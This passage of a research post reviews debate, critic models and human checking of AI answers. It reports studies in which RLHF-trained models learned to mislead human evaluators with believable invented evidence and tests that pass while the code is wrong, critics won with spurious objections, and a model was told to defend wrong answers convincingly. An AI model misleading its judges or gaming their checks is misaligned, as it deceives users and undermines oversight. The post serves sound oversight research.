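One of the post's examples shows that a judge's verdict can depend little on whether an objection is correct. A program contains a formula for the average length of a random walk that visits every point on a tree. For a walk starting at a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5: one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the second. One critique mistakenly gave the right answer as 6 and concluded that the formula had passed, and the judge then gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. Another mistakenly gave the right answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

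The researchers present the second critique as a successful counterexample. Its conclusion that the formula fails was right, but its arithmetic was wrong too. The judge had to answer in one word, with no working, so it could hardly have checked the arithmetic. When the researchers let the judge reason first on the programming problems, selection without a critic produced more accurate solutions than before. The critic then added less, but debate still did better.

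### Better answers from a worse judge

A critic can make the solver better while making the judge worse. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which a solver trained with a critic became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They think the problems were too easy, because the solver could already do most of them before training. They believe this is why the experimenters weakened the solver by limiting its private reasoning.

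The two outcomes are compatible because, as Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 20 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, the judge is right only 41 per cent of the time. But a correct solution still earns twice the reward of a wrong one on average, so training can still improve the solver.

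A person who reads one answer can't rely on averages in this way. She needs a verdict on that answer, and a judge with a J of 0.1 helps her very little. A solver's accuracy after training with a debate judge is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge can assess a single answer.

### People judging trained answers

In all of these experiments the judge was a model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human judges. In that study, 35 experienced readers assessed answers to QuALITY questions, and 10 engineering and computing students assessed programs. Some answers came from a model before it was trained for approval and some from the same model afterwards, and the evaluators did not know which. The readers could see the story but had only three minutes. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

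Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the answers hardly became more accurate.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Stories, general reward model | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

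In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Training changed how the model presented wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable.

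In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious weakness in the story results, which they found in the computer code. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not assess whether an answer was right. The model being trained was given only the opening. Chandna and colleagues checked the openings with GPT-4o, which judged them too short to settle the question in 86 to 89 per cent of cases, so the model could do little except guess and argue well.

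Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole story, used a newer version of Llama and had it reason before answering. Llama's accuracy rose above 70 per cent, with no sign of reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human study or the other two kinds of training.

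In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen's team said that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that it had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Both points have some merit, but the original paper described its training as standard and mentioned neither restriction. The figures for the story task are better read as an example of what can happen when nobody in the training process can see the truth than as an estimate for ordinary assistants. Chandna and colleagues do not doubt the general danger, and note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

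The programming result is more reliable. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues had observed that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the official set, which contains 34 on average.

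Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. After training, they often passed every test the students wrote, including tests that had not appeared in training, and their structure was harder to follow. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but they were checking the parts that training had already fixed.

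When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and people were far less likely to accept its remaining wrong answers.

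## What can replace the missing opponent in everyday use?

No substitute that researchers have tested does everything an opponent does. The ones that take the least effort mostly make people more cautious about both right and wrong answers. A separate critic model finds real flaws but also invents some, so the judge has to check its objections. She can work through an answer systematically without a second model, but only if she can list in advance everything that could be wrong with it.

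An opponent supplies evidence for another answer, a case to compare with the first, and a rebuttal. Someone with only one answer can recover parts of this, with effort that ranges from a minute's thought to running a second model and reading its output.

### Imagining the other side

The tenant could have asked herself why the model's answer might be wrong. That would have given her a rival answer to compare with the first, but only one she could think of herself.

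*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this strategy in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. People who considered the opposite showed less bias than people told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A specific question seems to work better than a general appeal, as it did for Brenner's students when they first rated the side they had not heard. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that considering the opposite also works for experts, who were less swayed by a suggested figure after listing arguments against it. But the effect can be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, the strategy lowered an inflated rating of a supplier's costs from 6.21 to 5.75 and did not significantly change the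 rating of its service.

General warnings have not helped much with AI advice either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, highlights on the words the model was unsure of, or advice that only implied its answer. Each method reduced over-reliance in some settings, but people generally got no better at relying on the model only when they should.

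In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) compared arguments that people come up with on their own with arguments that somebody supplies. Participants read a study suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their jobs, and then learned that the researchers had made it up. Of 366 people, 251 still leaned towards its conclusion. The table gives their average opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that risk-taking makes no difference.

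| Task after the retraction | Opinion at the start | After the retraction | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Writing three arguments for the opposite view | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Reading three such arguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Reading about the bias itself | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 |

Writing arguments had about a third of the effect of reading them, with the questionnaire as the baseline. The readers were also told to think of further arguments, so they may have benefited from both the reading and the thinking. The experiment measured whether opinions returned to where they began, not whether they were accurate.

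Considering the opposite may work mainly by moving people towards the middle. One explanation in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* is that people who think of a second possibility split the difference. When the answer is a number, this can bring them closer to the truth. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people answered factual questions, considered how they might be wrong, and answered again. Combining the two answers helped about ten times as much as simply asking for a second one. But the midpoint between yes and no is "unsure", which would not have helped the tenant decide whether to send her notice.

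*Could you be wrong* also demonstrates the question on language models, but a demonstration does not show how often the question would lead a model to correct a wrong answer. There is some reason to doubt that it often would. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters' average confidence of winning rose from 72.9 per cent at the start to 83.3 per cent at the end, although only one side can win. Even debaters who were told that their chances were 50 per cent ended at 57.1 per cent. These models were defending a side, but a model that has just given an answer may be in much the same position.

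### Asking the model for both sides

The tenant could instead have asked the model to argue for its answer and then against it. She would have had two cases to compare, although neither would have responded to the other.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims written to fool people. Half of the claims were true. GPT-3.5 read ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and explained whether each claim was true, and its verdict was right 78 per cent of the time. For a second group, it explained both why the claim was true and why it was false. The table gives people's accuracy on the claims that the single explanation got right and on those it got wrong.

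| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| The Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| The paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Seeing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. At those rates, the second side helps overall only if the model is right less than 60 per cent of the time. Most of the change came from people being more cautious. Those who saw both sides agreed less often with the model's wrong verdicts (44 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw one), but they also agreed less often with its right ones, so J rose only from 0.22 to 0.29. Each group gave only about 70 verdicts on claims with wrong explanations, so the rise could easily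 be chance.

When the same model argues both sides, a reader may have no way to tell which argument is right. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The explanation in favour cited Wikipedia for third place, and the explanation against cited Wikipedia for fifth, which was correct. A reader could have settled the matter by checking the Wikipedia paragraph, but with only the two explanations had to guess which was invented. At other times the model did not argue for its assigned side. In 27 per cent of the reasons people gave for their verdicts, they noted that both explanations reached the same conclusion.

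People who read the paragraphs were about as accurate overall as people who read one explanation (73 and 74 per cent), but took two and a half times as long. When the explanation was wrong, people who read both were less accurate than people who read only the paragraphs, so the evidence did not fully protect them from being misled.

When people did reject a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation repeated the facts that made a claim about a judge's death and burial true, but concluded that the claim was false. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models probably contradict themselves less, so their users would have this clue less often.

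*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that research on explanations and reliance has produced conflicting findings. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and accuracy did not improve. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from the American law school admission test were right 48.5 per cent of the time when they saw only a model's prediction and 72.5 per cent when they also read a language model's explanation. Explanations probably helped here because an admission-test question contains everything a reader needs to check them. Even so, people recovered from fewer than half of the model's errors.

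### A separate critic

A critic that had read both the answer and the lease could have shown the tenant clause 22 and explained why it defeats the argument from clause 9. For model judges, a first objection like this provided most of the benefit of a debate. Studies of people have mostly counted the flaws they find with a critic's help, which is weaker evidence of how often they reach the right verdict.

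In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people reported more flaws in an answer when they could see a model's critiques of it. Most of these flaws came directly from the critiques, and those alone were about as many as unassisted people found. People with critiques must therefore have found fewer flaws on their own than unassisted people did, perhaps because the model had already listed them or because people looked less hard.

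In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Model critics caught substantially more of these bugs than people paid to review the code, but they also invented problems. People working with a critic wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, with fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than the critic produced by itself. The researchers asked contractors to rate several features of each critique separately, because a critique with one serious bug and one false claim may be more useful than one with two accurate but minor complaints. That depends on whether the reader can tell which claim is false, which a programmer usually can but someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may not be able to do.

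False alarms matter even more when people use a critic every day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that reviews proposed code changes at OpenAI. They let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the value of each reported flaw to be as high as possible, where the value is

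P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take three hours to repair later, a programmer needs 15 minutes to check a bug report, and a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes. A report with a 40 per cent chance of being correct then saves an average of 0.4 × 180 − 15 − 0.6 × 30 = 39 minutes. A report of a spelling mistake in a comment may not be worth reading even if it is certain to be correct.

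Programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. That rate is only a rough guide to the reviewer's accuracy, since people can follow bad advice and ignore good advice. The reviewer found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines. A critic with only the model's answer and clause 9 would likewise have been of little use to the tenant.

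A developer should not simply give users the critic from training. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a critic that raises too many alarms is tolerable in training but not for a person who has to check each one. A critic trained against a judge may also learn to object to nearly everything.

The opposite danger is that people treat the critic's silence as proof that an answer is correct. Suppose an assistant is right nine times in ten, and a critic objects to 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its correct ones. Of 1,000 answers, the critic passes 810 correct ones and 40 wrong ones, so 4.7 per cent of the answers it passes are wrong. That is roughly half the original 10 per cent risk, which may still be too high for someone about to rent a new flat.

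A critique can also influence judgments it does not settle. In a small trial for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove much, but reviewers who read the same critique may all overlook whatever it leaves out.

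### Checking the answer piece by piece

Zhang and colleagues propose that the person choose what to check. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Their example is a conference organiser checking a model's claim that its timetable has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, she lists every requirement, including that sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. She then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, she rejects the timetable.

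This restores some of the opponent's search for contrary evidence, because the model cannot steer her away from a requirement she has drawn. She still has no rival timetable to compare with this one.

The organiser sets the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim, *δ*, and of rejecting a true one, *γ*. More checks reduce the first risk but increase the second, because a true claim has to pass every check and she may misread a record.

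If the list has *N* requirements and the timetable breaks at least one, each draw finds a broken requirement with a probability of at least 1/*N*. If she carries out a check correctly with probability *c*, a false claim passes one check with a probability of at most

*q* = 1 − *c*/*N*,

and it passes *n* checks with a probability of at most *q*ⁿ. She can accept the timetable once *q*ⁿ falls to *δ*. With 100 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.05, this takes 332 checks, far more than the 20 that Zhang and colleagues allow her.

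Drawing requirements at random wastes checks here, because she will check some several times and may never reach others. Going through the list twice would take 200 checks, and if her mistakes are independent, she would overlook a single conflict only 1 per cent of the time.

Random checks work better when each one covers the whole answer. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones, which is much quicker than repeating the full calculation. If the product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so five checks done without mistakes, each with a new random column, would all miss the error at most once in 32 attempts.

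Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error, though nobody has tested the procedure on people. On their assumptions, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3 per cent with five quick checks and 6.2 per cent with one full multiplication, where a person is more likely to make a mistake. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, its figure would fall to 3.4 per cent and the quick checks would lose most of their advantage.

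In a simulation of a looser version, one model answered a question and another could accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest point. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set from many fields. In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the first model never changed it.

| Questions | Answering model / verifier | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | J |
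|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 0.52 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | −0.07 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 0.37 |

A J of about 0.5 is high for a model judge that hears no opponent, so questioning a lone advocate can evidently work. But the Haiku model that did well on GPQA Diamond accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones on the harder questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. These verifiers chose their own questions rather than following a list, so the results do not test the proposed procedure.

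Zhang and colleagues also had Sonnet deliberately defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6 per cent of these on GPQA Diamond, or 9 per cent when Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Both figures are below the 15 per cent for Sonnet's honest mistakes. Those mistakes came on questions that were hard for Sonnet and probably for Haiku too, which may partly explain the difference. It is still a reason not to use planted lies to predict how well a judge will catch ordinary errors.

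The tenant could apply the method without drawing anything at random, by going through the lease clause by clause and asking whether each one changes when notice takes effect. Her list would include clause 22 because it would come from the lease and not from the model's answer. This is manageable for a fourteen-page lease, but many questions, such as which job to take, have no complete list of things to check.

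### Deciding when to pay for an opponent

A judge could save money by asking for a critique only when she feels unsure, or by giving no verdict in those cases. Both approaches require her to know when she is likely to be wrong. People who judged lone advocates were often confident in their mistakes. Model judges have a similar problem. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident. In a quarter of cases, it stayed more than 98 per cent confident while reversing its verdict when the two answers swapped places. The tenant would not have asked for a critique, because every check she made supported the answer.

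The cost of a mistake is a better guide. The hypothetical judge from earlier accepts 60 per cent of wrong answers on her own and 20 per cent with an opponent. Suppose that a critic helps her just as much, but that its invented flaws also reduce her acceptance of correct answers from 90 to 85 per cent. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, a critique is worth on average

0.1 × 0.4 × *L* − 0.9 × 0.05 × *R* − *C*,

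where *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *R* is the cost of rejecting a correct one, and *C* is the price of the critique, including the time it takes to read. The table sets *C* at £3 and uses invented figures for the rest.

| Question | *L* | *R* | Average value of a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to eat tonight | £20 | £4 | −£2.38 |
| How to calculate a household budget | £100 | £10 | £0.55 |
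| When to give notice on a flat | £2,000 | £40 | £75.20 |

The £2,000 is two months' rent on a new flat that the tenant would have taken too early. For the budget, the critique is worth barely more than it costs, but it would be worth £12.70 if the assistant were right only six times in ten. The user therefore needs to know both what a mistake would cost and roughly how reliable the assistant is on her kind of question.

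She can request slightly fewer critiques by asking only about answers she is about to accept. Out of 1,000 answers, she would accept 810 correct ones and 60 wrong ones without help, so she would need 870 critiques and could still catch every wrong answer the critic would have helped her catch. Asking only about the answers she doubts would take far fewer critiques, but she would miss any of those 60 wrong answers that she felt sure were correct.

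To replace the invented figures, experimenters would have to measure how often people accept correct and wrong answers, with and without a critique. The studies of human reviewers do not provide those rates because they counted flaws and bugs.
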